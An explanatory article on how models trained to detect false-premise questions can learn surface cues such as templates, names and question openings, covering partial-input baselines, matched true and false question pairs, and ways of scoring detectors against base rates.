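# Surface cues and shortcut learning in models trained to detect false premises

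## What is a false-premise question, and when does a detector take a shortcut?

A false-premise question takes something untrue for granted, so a direct answer would accept the error. For example, answering "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" with any date concedes that Watt invented it. Many such questions are honest mistakes, because people tend to ask about things they do not know well. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) found a false assumption in about a quarter of the questions they sampled from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations.

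Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, still often answer false-premise questions as asked. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, failed to challenge 26 to 42% of false assumptions. Developers respond by training models to object. Much of the training data comes from fixed question patterns with the names changed, so a model can learn the pattern without ever checking the fact.

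### Presuppositions

Linguists call an assumption of this kind a presupposition, meaning something the speaker treats as already settled rather than the point of the sentence. Particular words and constructions carry presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which presupposes that somebody stole the tarts. The question "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still presupposes the theft but leaves open whether the knave did it.

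Belnap and Steel give a stricter definition for questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry *Questions*. A question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" has a true answer only if Watt invented the airplane at some time. A reply that denies the presupposition is called a "corrective answer", and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer.

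Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, use the question "How many eyes does the sun have?". They write facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The question asks for a quantity attached to the triple (sun, has property, eye), and since that triple is false, the question rests on a false premise. "Does the sun have eyes?" asks whether the triple holds, so it presupposes nothing about eyes, and "no" is a complete and correct answer. But some yes/no questions do have presuppositions. For example, "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place.

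Researchers do not all define false-premise questions the same way. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *KG-FPQ*, count "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" as one, although "no" is a correct answer (Lennon died in New York). They also ask "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?", which is a false-premise question in the sense used here. Almost all the models they tested did worse on the second form, so results on the yes/no form probably overstate how well a model handles false premises.

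"None" is a correct, if pedantic, answer to the question of how many eyes the sun has, so the question has no presupposition under the strict definition. Yu and colleagues use a looser, pragmatic definition, in which a presupposition is whatever a speaker would normally expect both sides to accept already. Under this definition, the question presupposes that the sun has eyes, because anyone who asks it in earnest must think so. The looser definition is less precise, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about whether a question makes a given assumption. Invention questions are less ambiguous, because no year is the right answer to the question about Watt.

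### Missing information and missing knowledge

A question can lack a good answer for reasons other than a false premise. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, read 100 questions that annotators had marked unanswerable in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia pages. They attributed 30% to a presupposition that the page did not support. One example was "What is the stock symbol for mars candy", which has no answer because Mars is not publicly traded. Another 9% failed because the system could not know what the question referred to, as in "what kind of vw jetta do i have". That question has no false premise, so the right response is to ask for details rather than correct the user. In another 6%, the search had retrieved the wrong page.

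Even the 30% figure should be read with caution, because Kim and colleagues checked each presupposition against a single Wikipedia page, and a page can fail to support a true claim. Yu and colleagues instead judged presuppositions by general world knowledge and put the share of false ones in Natural Questions below 5%. A system that treats every unconfirmed premise as false will reject many true ones.

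A model may also miss a false premise because it does not know the relevant fact. If it never learned where Lennon died, it cannot be expected to object to a question about his death in Liverpool. Zhu and colleagues control for this by first asking the model a yes/no question about the true fact, and ask the false version only if it answers "yes". But ignorance explains less than one might think. When Hu and colleagues asked several older models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, GPT-3 replied that they are larger. Asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it said they do not, so it had the knowledge but did not use it to answer the question about size.

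### What a premise detector has to do

A premise detector is any model, classifier or prompted procedure that decides whether a question rests on a false premise, including a chat model that rebuts such questions. Doing this properly takes four steps. For the question about Watt, the detector must find the assumption ("James Watt invented the airplane"), recall or look up who invented the airplane, compare the two, and respond with an answer or a correction.

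Kim and colleagues built a system that handles these tasks in separate components, so its errors are easy to locate. Their rule-based program for finding assumptions produced 162 from 53 questions, and 134 of those were valid. In one failure, it read "Bachelor's degree" as a possessive like "Elsa's sister" and concluded that some bachelor has a degree. Learned models make subtler mistakes at the same step. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) changed the words that carried an assumption so that it no longer followed from the sentence. The models recognised this in only 24 to 52% of cases, apparently because the sentence structure still looked right.

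Detectors that compare a claim with the facts typically fail by raising false alarms, meaning they reject questions whose premises are true. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) studied systems that extract each presupposition and then fact-check it, and found that the checkers tend to reject whatever they cannot prove. A false alarm by itself therefore does not show that the detector ignored the claim, since it may have checked the claim and judged it too harshly.

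A reply to a false-premise question is more helpful if it names the error. Kim and colleagues asked five people to compare replies to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. The participants preferred a reply that identified the unsupported assumption to a reply stating only that the question was unanswerable. They also preferred it to a control reply padded with a random sentence on the topic, so length alone does not explain the result.

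A chat model is not divided into such components. Developers typically show it a question and the reply they want, and adjust the model until it produces similar replies. This procedure does not check how the model arrives at a reply, so it does not correct a simpler method that gives the same replies on the training questions.

### Templates and name swaps

Writing false-premise questions by hand is slow. Hu and colleagues employed twenty annotators to produce 2,365, each with a corrected version. Zhu and colleagues generated about 178,000 from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples. For example, they took the true triple (John Lennon, place of death, New York City) and replaced the last item with Liverpool. A language model wrote a question around the true triple, and a simple text replacement then inserted the false name. *Syn-QA2* (Daswani, Sawant and Kim, 2024) and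 *IRB* (2026) also create false-premise questions by altering entries in structured data.

The easiest method uses a template instead of a language model. A template is a fixed question frame with slots for names, such as "When did X invent Y?". If the developer fills the slots from a true triple, the question is fine, and swapping one name gives it a false premise. The developer knows the correct label without reading the question, because the label follows from the table of facts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does this for statements, with one template for each of 37 relations. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "Marine Corps" is false. The method is safe only for relations where each subject has a single correct object, or nearly so. A person can hold two citizenships, for instance, so swapping one country for another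 may produce another true statement.

If the developer keeps both the true and the false version of each question, the template carries no information about the label. If only the false versions go into the training data, the model can learn to respond to the template instead of the false premise. Developers can easily leave out the true versions because they want to teach the model to object, and the true versions look like ordinary questions, which are already plentiful.

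### Two rules that fit the same data

A surface cue is a feature of a question that a model can pick up without checking whether the premise is true, such as the question's opening words, length, names or topic. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a surface cue because the cue predicted the label in training. The rule fails when the cue no longer predicts whether the premise is true.

The term "shortcut" comes from machine learning more broadly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could sort these pictures by shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The trained network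 did very well on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers moved the objects to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to sort by position.

The same thing can happen with premises. Suppose a developer trains a model on 250 questions of the form "When did X invent Y?" Each has a false premise, and the desired reply is a rebuttal. The training data also includes 10,000 ordinary questions in other forms, all with true premises and normal answers. (In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found about 250 such invention questions in the training data of Tülu 3, an open language model.) The model might learn either of two rules.

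| Rule | 250 false invention questions | 10,000 ordinary questions | "When did Alfred Nobel invent dynamite?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject this format | 250 rejected | 10,000 answered | Rejected, wrongly |
| Reject if X did not invent Y | 250 rejected | 10,000 answered | Answered, correctly |

Both rules make no errors on the 10,250 training questions, so the training score cannot distinguish them. Holding back some of the data for testing does not help. If the developer sets aside a fifth of it, or 50 invention questions and 2,000 ordinary ones, both rules get all 2,050 right. Writing a thousand new false invention questions with names the model never saw in training would not help either, because the format rule correctly rejects those too.

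A true question in the rejected format distinguishes the two rules. Nobel did invent dynamite, so a model following the format rule wrongly rejects the question's premise, while one following the truth rule gives a date. A test that sets such a question beside a false one of the same form uses a matched pair. A false premise in a new format also distinguishes the rules. The format rule gives no basis for rejecting "What year saw James Watt's invention of the airplane?", so a model that learned only that rule may well supply a year.

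Both rules fit the training data, but the format rule is simpler. It only requires the model to recognize about four fixed words, while the truth rule requires it to recall who invented each thing and compare that with the name in the question. It seems reasonable to expect a model to tend towards the format rule, though it can end up with a mixture of the two and reject invention questions with true premises some of the time. Adding such questions to the training set favours the truth rule, because the format rule misclassifies them and the truth rule doesn't.

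Format is only one candidate. There are four cues that a premise detector might plausibly pick up:

- The wording of a template can give the label away, and a larger stock of templates is no guarantee against it: *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) acknowledges that a model trained on 36 of them can learn to recognise the templates.
- The opening of the question, such as "When did" or "Why", may predict a rebuttal even when the rest of the wording varies.
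- Unfamiliar names may prompt a rejection if the false questions in training mentioned obscure people and things more often than the true ones did.
- The topic may do the same, so that a model trained on many false questions about inventions, say, grows suspicious of inventions in general.

### The cost to users

A model with the format rule scores very well on a test made up only of false-premise questions because it catches all the false invention questions. A developer comparing it with an earlier model would conclude that it had become less gullible, but would not see that it now denies true facts. Murray and colleagues report an arithmetic example in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

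How much this matters depends on how often people ask questions with true premises, and mostly they do. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. At that rate, 1,000 questions would include 130 with false premises and 870 without. If a model goes from catching half of the false premises to catching all of them, it gives 65 more correct responses. But if it also starts rejecting one in ten of the true ones, it makes 87 new mistakes and is worse overall. It would break even if its false-alarm rate rose by about 7.5 percentage points.

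These numbers come from a small sample of 100 and may not hold in fields such as medicine and law, where Wang and colleagues expect false premises to be more common because lay people know less. The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. Going along with a false belief about a drug could do far more harm than a needless correction about dynamite. But a false alarm can still do harm when the user can't recognise it. Someone who asks when Nobel invented dynamite may be unsure that he did, and a confident denial could leave them believing that he did not.

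## Can the label be guessed from the wording alone?

A developer can check a dataset for shortcuts before training a chat model on it by removing the information the task requires and training a simple classifier on what is left. If the classifier predicts the labels better than chance, the remaining text contains cues to the labels. Researchers call this test a partial-input baseline.

The training set in the earlier example has 250 false invention questions and 10,000 true questions in other formats. With the names and inventions blanked out, each false question reads "When did [name] invent [thing]?" Nobody could tell from this wording whether the premise is true, but a classifier could still label every question correctly, because only the false questions have that format.

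### Giveaway words in natural language inference

The best-known uses of the test are in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers call the first sentence the premise and the second the hypothesis, but calling the first one the "context" here avoids confusion with the premise of a question.

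Crowd workers built SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 such pairs, by reading photo captions and writing one hypothesis per caption for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and pairs of adjacent words each one contained. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

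The cues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. When they wrote a sentence that the caption implied, they used vaguer words, such as "animals" for dogs, and tended to write less. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example for a caption about two dogs running through a field.

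*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, the classifier did better than always guessing the most common label, but that doesn't always mean the wording is at fault. In one dataset, many hypotheses said that someone or something was sentient or aware during an event, and the classifier scored 87%, compared with 65% for the most common label. It could often get these right from general knowledge that a model can legitimately use, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

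Another of the ten datasets resembles a set of name-swapped questions. Its builders took sentences such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient" and replaced the pronoun with the right noun ("dogs") or the wrong one ("people"). The classifier scored 50%, which is chance. One would hope for this score when a dataset keeps both versions of each sentence, and this dataset also had fewer giveaway words than SNLI. However, the best published model that read both the original and the rewritten sentence scored only 49.5%, so the task may have been too hard for the models of the time.

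*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that labels could also be predicted from the hypotheses alone when language models wrote them. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns. A developer who has a language model write both the true-premise and false-premise questions should therefore still test whether the label can be guessed from the wording alone.

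### Fact-checking and unanswerable questions

Fact-checking data is closer to false-premise questions, because someone has to make up false claims. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A model is supposed to decide whether the evidence supports each claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, 2019) trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on the claims without any evidence. It scored 62%, against 33% for always guessing one label. The easiest way to make a true sentence false is to negate it, and 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training data were in refuted claims.

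BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so it might have used facts from there to identify some of the false claims. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older kind of classifier twice. It scored 57% when it started with word representations learned from a large body of text, and 54% when it started with random ones. Outside knowledge seems to have helped a little, but most of the advantage over chance remained without it.

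Some fact-checking datasets have weaker cues. In *AmbiFC* (2021), a classifier given only the claim distinguished supported from refuted claims with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for always guessing the more common label.

SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can tell when a paragraph doesn't answer a question. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had crowd workers write more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that looked like answerable ones. They also generated two kinds of unanswerable question automatically, and trained and tested models on each kind separately. The table gives the best model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer and gives full credit for declining to answer an unanswerable question.

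| How the unanswerable questions were made | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers wrote them | 67.6 |
| A program paired an existing question with another paragraph of the same article | 83.0 |
| A program swapped names and numbers, or replaced words with their opposites | 89.6 |

The last method is much like the name swaps that produce false-premise questions, so a high score on machine-made questions may be a poor predictor of how a model would do on human ones. The models may have identified the machine-made questions without relying on the wording, because they also read the paragraphs and could have noticed that a swapped-in name did not appear there.

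The human-written questions also contained cues. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, compared with only a third of all the training questions. They then negated the test questions, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and counted how often BERT still gave the original answer. It did so less than 3% of the time when trained on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 48 to 94% when trained on four other datasets. A model could get this result by understanding negation better or by treating "n't" as a sign that a question is unanswerable. Sen and Saffari think the second explanation is more likely.

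Few of the labels can be guessed from negation, though. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that only 9% involved adding or removing a negation. Asai and Choi (2020) report a consistent result in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*. They trained BERT to predict from the question alone whether it was answerable, and it scored 63% on SQuAD 2.0, where chance was 50%. A model that was also given the paragraph scored 94%.

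On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, the question-only model scored 73%, while always guessing the more common label would score 59%. Asai and Choi examined 50 searches that both this model and the full model had judged correctly, and found that 32% were too vague or were not valid questions. It is reasonable to judge such questions by their wording.

### Adapting the test to false-premise questions

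In the tests above, the researchers hid a separate text, such as the caption or the evidence. A question like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" has no such text to hide, and a pretrained language model may well detect the mismatch between "James Watt" and "airplane" using facts learned in training. To test the wording alone, the developer therefore needs to hide part of the question, use a classifier with no knowledge of the world, or do both.

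| What the classifier reads | Example | What a score above chance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The template, with names masked | When did [name] invent [thing]? | Some templates mostly have one label |
| One name, without the template | James Watt | Some names, or kinds of name, mostly have one label |
| Word counts | airplane, did, invent, James, the, Watt, when | Particular words predict the label |
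| Length | 7 words | False questions tend to be longer or shorter |
| The first two words | When did | Some types of question mostly have one label |

Masking the names gives the clearest result, because it leaves no fact to check. If the classifier still beats chance, it is predicting labels from the templates, and the developer can add questions with true premises to the templates that have too few.

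Results based on names are harder to interpret. A classifier given "James Watt" and "airplane" together may infer that the question is about an invention and use the fact that Watt did not invent the airplane. Giving it one name at a time avoids this. If "James Watt" alone predicts a false premise, the developer may have used him too often as the wrong inventor. When some of the names are made up, their spelling alone may reveal this, and a classifier given only short sequences of letters can test for that.

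A word-count classifier reads every word but ignores the order. In its simplest form, it gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, with a high total meaning "false premise". Suppose the data contains four questions of the form "When did X invent Y?":

- Watt and the steam engine (treated as true, though Watt in fact improved an existing engine)
- the Wright brothers and the airplane (true)
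- Watt and the airplane (false)
- the Wright brothers and the steam engine (false)

Each name appears once in a true question and once in a false one. Whatever the weights are, the totals for the two true questions add up to the same number as the totals for the two false ones, so no set of weights can classify all four correctly. A classifier trained on many such swaps should score close to chance. If it scores well above chance on real data, individual words probably correlate with the labels.

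Classifiers that see only a question's length or its opening words are narrower tests that help to locate a problem. A length-only classifier might beat chance, for instance, because questions with false premises often contain an extra clause. An opening such as "Why" might also predict false premises in questions from real users, because people ask "why" about things that aren't so. That pattern would come from how people ask questions rather than from a flaw in the data, but a model could still use it instead of checking the premise.

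The developer also has to work out what score to expect by chance. In the set of 10,250 questions, a classifier that calls every premise true is right 97.6% of the time. Averaging the accuracy on true-premise and false-premise questions is better, because it gives that classifier 50% and the format rule 100%. Raw scores can also mislead on SQuAD 2.0. Sen and Saffari's model scored 49.5 without reading any of the question, compared with 75.6 normally, but half the test questions were unanswerable, so a model that always declined to answer would have scored about 50.

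Small test sets also add noise. With 100 true and 100 false questions, a classifier that guesses at random will fairly often score 55%, so a score below about 57% is weak evidence that the wording reveals the label.

### Results on false-premise data

The closest published result comes from CREPE, the collection of Reddit questions. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to detect false presuppositions from the questions alone. It scored 66.9 on a measure that averages performance on the two labels. Always answering "no false presupposition" scores 42.9. Models that also looked up Wikipedia passages scored about the same, at 66.3 and 67.1. Yu and colleagues suspect that a bias in the questions helped the question-only model.

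They may be right, but RoBERTa was given the whole question and had already learned a lot about the world, so it may have recognised some of the false assumptions. A word-count classifier could help settle this, but a search found no such baselines for CREPE, FalseQA (the hand-written questions of Hu and colleagues) or other false-premise data.

The need for a word-only baseline is less obvious for FalseQA, because annotators made each true question by lightly editing a false one. The false questions average 10.6 words or punctuation marks and the true ones 10.4, so length is probably a weak cue. Words that appear in both versions can't predict the label either, but the edited words can. In one pair, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became a question about Bill Gates. If the annotators often chose famous scientists for the false questions, those names would predict the label.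 The best classifier that Hu and colleagues trained only to sort true questions from false ones was right 86.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. Without a word-only baseline, it's hard to know how much of the improvement over chance came from checking premises.

### What the test can miss

Data may contain cues to the label even when a classifier that sees only part of the input scores at chance, because some cues only work in combination. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed this by planting a code word in each sentence of an inference pair. Neither code word identified the label alone, but the two together did. A classifier that read only one sentence could do no better than chance, while one that read both could get every label right without understanding either.

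False-premise data could accidentally contain two cues that predict the label only in combination. Suppose questions about inventions mention famous people when the premise is false and obscure people when it is true, while questions about discoveries do the reverse. If these four groups are the same size, neither the question template nor the person's fame predicts the label alone. A model that reads the whole question could combine the two cues and label every question correctly without checking any premises.

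A model doesn't necessarily use every cue in its training data. If a classifier beats chance on partial input, the data must contain a cue, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that other models rely on it. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, give an example from COPA, a test in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The correct answers to some questions can be guessed without reading about the event. A version of RoBERTa trained on only 16 examples scored 77.0% on those questions and 77.4% on the rest, so it doesn't seem to have used the cue. With 100 training examples, it scored 84.6% on those questions and 80.0% on the rest.

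Researchers can find out whether a model uses a cue by testing it on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. Gururangan and colleagues took a first step by dividing the SNLI test questions into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given both the premise and the hypothesis scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second. This suggests that the models relied on the same cues as the classifier, but the second group may also have been harder for other reasons.

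Schuster and colleagues wrote new claims and evidence so that each claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence. A model given only the claim must then score 50%. BERT, given both the claim and the evidence, scored 86% on the original data and 58% on the new pairs. Some of the new evidence was fictional, such as a statement that the English actor Tim Roth is American, so a model that relied on facts learned in training instead of the evidence would also have lost points.

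McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models rely on word overlap between the context and the hypothesis, a cue that no hypothesis-only classifier could find. In MultiNLI's training data, when all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the context, the context implied the hypothesis in 2,158 cases and did not in 261. A model could learn to look for shared words and ignore their order. It would then wrongly predict that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors."

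McCoy and colleagues used 30 templates to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which this rule or a narrower version of it gives the right answer half the time. Four models trained on MultiNLI scored almost perfectly on the pairs where the rule was right, but mostly below 10% on the pairs where it was wrong, where chance was 50%. Crowd workers scored 75% on the first group and 77% on the second, so the pairs that broke the rule were not harder in themselves.

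Kavumba and colleagues later repeated the test with RoBERTa, trained on only 16 MultiNLI examples per label. It scored 98.7% on examples where the rule was right and 7.4% on those where the rule was wrong. A small training set had been enough to avoid the cue in COPA, but not this one.

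## How are matched true and false questions built and scored?

Looking for cues in a dataset one at a time is slow, and a tester may miss some. Matched pairs can test for many cues at once. For example:

- When did James Watt invent the airplane?
- When did the Wright brothers invent the airplane?

The two questions share their opening words, template and topic. A detector that uses only those features gives both questions the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. The same is true of any rule that ignores the part that changed, including rules the tester never thought of. But the second question is one word longer, so a rule based on length could still distinguish them. Using "Orville Wright" instead would prevent that.

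The same reasoning lies behind the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives its best-known example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to say what "it" refers to. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets exactly one of the two versions right.

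Levesque also restricted which words could change. He ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", because only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. He also ruled out a sentence in which either a racecar or a school bus was "going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. A program could solve either pair by matching words. Both problems also arise when someone swaps names in a question.

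### Editing false questions into true ones

Hu and colleagues built the pairs in FalseQA by hand. They first wrote 29 false-premise questions and sorted them into eight kinds of error and six question formats. One kind of error is an event that never happened, as in "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", and another is a contradiction, as in "How to sit down while walking?". They then asked annotators to write more questions, spread across the categories. Annotators received words such as "tennis" as prompts, each with a short example sentence, and could skip any word that gave them no ideas.

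For each false question, the annotator explained the error and then changed the question as little as possible to make the premise true. Hu and colleagues wanted the true versions because annotators tend to settle into a fixed style, which a model could learn to recognise. Of the 2,365 pairs, 1,187 were for training, 491 for tuning and 687 for testing.

### Swapping names and checking the result

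Daswani and colleagues automated most of this work for Syn-QA2. They chose 21 relations, such as "relative of" and "educated at", from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and sampled pairs of names for each. For each true triple (two names and the relation between them), they replaced the first name with a similar one, judging similarity by how many Wikidata properties the two shared, such as occupation, birthplace and awards. If no name was similar enough, they skipped the triple. They wrote question templates for the relations and filled them with both the true and altered triples.

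For example, Wikidata lists the Indian actors Imran Khan and Aamir Khan as relatives. Replacing Imran Khan with another actor, Ranbir Kapoor, gives the false-premise question "What is the familial connection between Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan?"

This procedure produced 1,953 candidate pairs. Daswani and colleagues checked them by hand and removed the roughly 40% in which the swap had not made the premise false, leaving 1,165. These swaps probably failed partly because the program looked for similar people, who often have facts in common. "Educated at" was one of the properties used to measure similarity, so a replacement could easily have gone to the same university as the original. A developer who skips the manual check may train a model to deny true premises.

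The other part of Syn-QA2 comes from HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The questions made from a single Wikidata triple are called single-hop. HotpotQA supplies the articles needed for each question and some irrelevant ones, called distractors. When the title of a needed article appeared in the question, Daswani and colleagues replaced it with the title of the most similar distractor.

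Daswani and colleagues measured how similar two entities were by counting the Wikipedia categories they shared. For instance, Roger O. Egeberg and Steven K. Galson are both in "American public health doctors" and "Articles with ISNI identifiers", though the second is a maintenance category that gives almost no information about either man. After removing nonsensical questions and those without a false premise, the researchers kept 647 of 893 candidate pairs.

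### What differs within a pair

A pair only rules out cues in the words that stay the same, so it matters how much changes.

| Dataset | False premise | True premise | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | List a software that is developed by Edison. | List a software that is developed by Bill Gates. | One name |
| FalseQA | What was the place where the tennis match was launched in the 1200s? | What was the place where the French Open was held in 2021? | The event, the verb and the date |
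| Syn-QA2 | What is the familial connection between Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan? | What is the familial connection between Imran Khan and Aamir Khan? | One name |

In the tennis pair, a detector could get both questions right without knowing anything about the history of tennis, by rejecting old dates or the odd phrase "match was launched". The pair still catches a detector that relies on the opening words "What was the place where".

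The Edison pair is much more closely matched. A detector can't tell its two questions apart by verb, topic or format, but it could still use the name. The third pair also differs only in a name, but both men in the true question are called Khan. A detector that relies on relatives sharing a surname would get both questions right without knowing anything about either family.

### Scoring questions and pairs

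Four measures are useful for a set of matched pairs:

- The hit rate is the share of false-premise questions that the detector rejects.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of true-premise questions that it rejects.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of question.
- Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which it judges both questions correctly.

The table shows how some simple detectors would score.

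| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Rejects half of the templates, whatever the names | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each question | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Judges 60% of pairs correctly and rejects both questions in the rest | 100% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

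The first three detectors ignore the changed words, so they get exactly one question right in every pair, scoring 50% per question and 0% per pair. The coin does better on pairs only because it sometimes gets both questions right by luck. Chat models' replies can also vary at random, so a low pair accuracy doesn't necessarily show that a model checks anything.

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recommends this stricter scoring for Winograd sentences. RoBERTa, trained on a larger collection of similar sentences, got 89.7% of the original sentences right but only 79.4% of the pairs.

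If a paper reports only the accuracy on each kind of question, a reader can still work out limits on the pair accuracy. Let *a* be the hit rate and *b* the share of true-premise questions that the detector accepts, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Every pair has one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both verdicts right | *p* |
| Both questions rejected | *r* |
| Both questions accepted | *s* |
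| Both verdicts wrong | *w* |

The detector rejects the false question in the first two outcomes, so *a* = *p* + *r*. It accepts the true question in the first and third, so *b* = *p* + *s*. Pair accuracy *p* therefore can't be higher than either *a* or *b*. Adding the two equations gives *a* + *b* = 2*p* + *r* + *s*. Since the four shares add up to 1, this simplifies to:

*p* = *a* + *b* − 1 + *w*

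The share *w* can't be negative, so *p* is at least *a* + *b* − 1. It can't be below zero either. The limits are therefore:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *p* ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The FalseQA classifier with an overall accuracy of 86.6%, for example, rejected 86.0% of the false questions, so it must have accepted about 87.2% of the true ones. Hu and colleagues did not report its pair accuracy, but these figures put it between about 73% and 86%.

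The value of *w* also helps distinguish guessing from reliance on format. Random guessing gets both verdicts right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. A detector that checks the premise in a quarter of the pairs and otherwise follows the format would also have a pair accuracy of 25%, but it would never get both wrong. RoBERTa's pair accuracy of 79.4% is as low as its score on single sentences allows, so it almost never got both sentences of a pair wrong.

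Zhu and colleagues count only the pairs in which the model accepted the true version, so their accuracy on false yes/no questions is *p* divided by *b*, which can be much higher than *p*. For example, Llama2-13B-Chat correctly answered "no" to between 88% and 99% of the false yes/no questions about the arts, depending on how the false name was chosen. But it answered "yes" to far fewer than half of the true questions, so its pair accuracy must have been below 50%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model tends to favour one answer whatever the question.

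### What share of rejections is justified?

Half the questions in a matched test have false premises, but in ordinary use the share is probably much lower. If *q* is the share of questions with false premises, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of rejections that are justified = *qh* / (*qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

The numerator is the number of correct rejections, and the denominator is the total number of rejections. The table shows the result for a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

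| Share of false premises | Where the figure comes from | Justified rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A matched test | 90% |
| 25% | Reddit questions in CREPE | 75% |
| 13% | Chatbot questions from WildChat | 57% |
| 5% | Upper estimate for Google searches in Natural Questions | 32% |

So the same detector could be right in nine out of ten of its objections on a test, but in only about a third of its objections to search queries. On the matched test, 87% of the FalseQA classifier's rejections were correct. If it kept the same hit and false-alarm rates on chatbot questions with 13% false premises, only about half of its rejections would be correct. But its false-alarm rate might well be lower there, because ordinary questions don't resemble false ones as closely as the edited questions in FalseQA do.

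Wang and colleagues adjust for the base rate in another way. They multiply a method's score on false-premise questions by 0.13 and its score on true-premise questions by 0.87, then add the two. This is a better estimate of how users would fare, but a model that never objects would get 87% if the score were simple accuracy. Pair accuracy is therefore worth reporting as well, because the same model would score zero on it.

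### What a correct pair can't rule out

A detector that gets both questions of a pair right must have used the words that differ between them, unless it guessed correctly by chance. But it may have used those words without checking whether the premise is true.

For instance, the two names may differ in popularity. Bill Gates and Edison are both famous, but a program that swaps names can easily replace a well-known person with an obscure one. In Syn-QA2, the replacement had to share several recorded properties with the original, which may favour people with detailed Wikidata entries. If a detector treats famous names as a sign that a question is true or false, its score could then overstate or understate how well it detects false premises. One solution is to use every name equally often in true and false questions, as in the earlier set of four questions about Watt and the Wright brothers.

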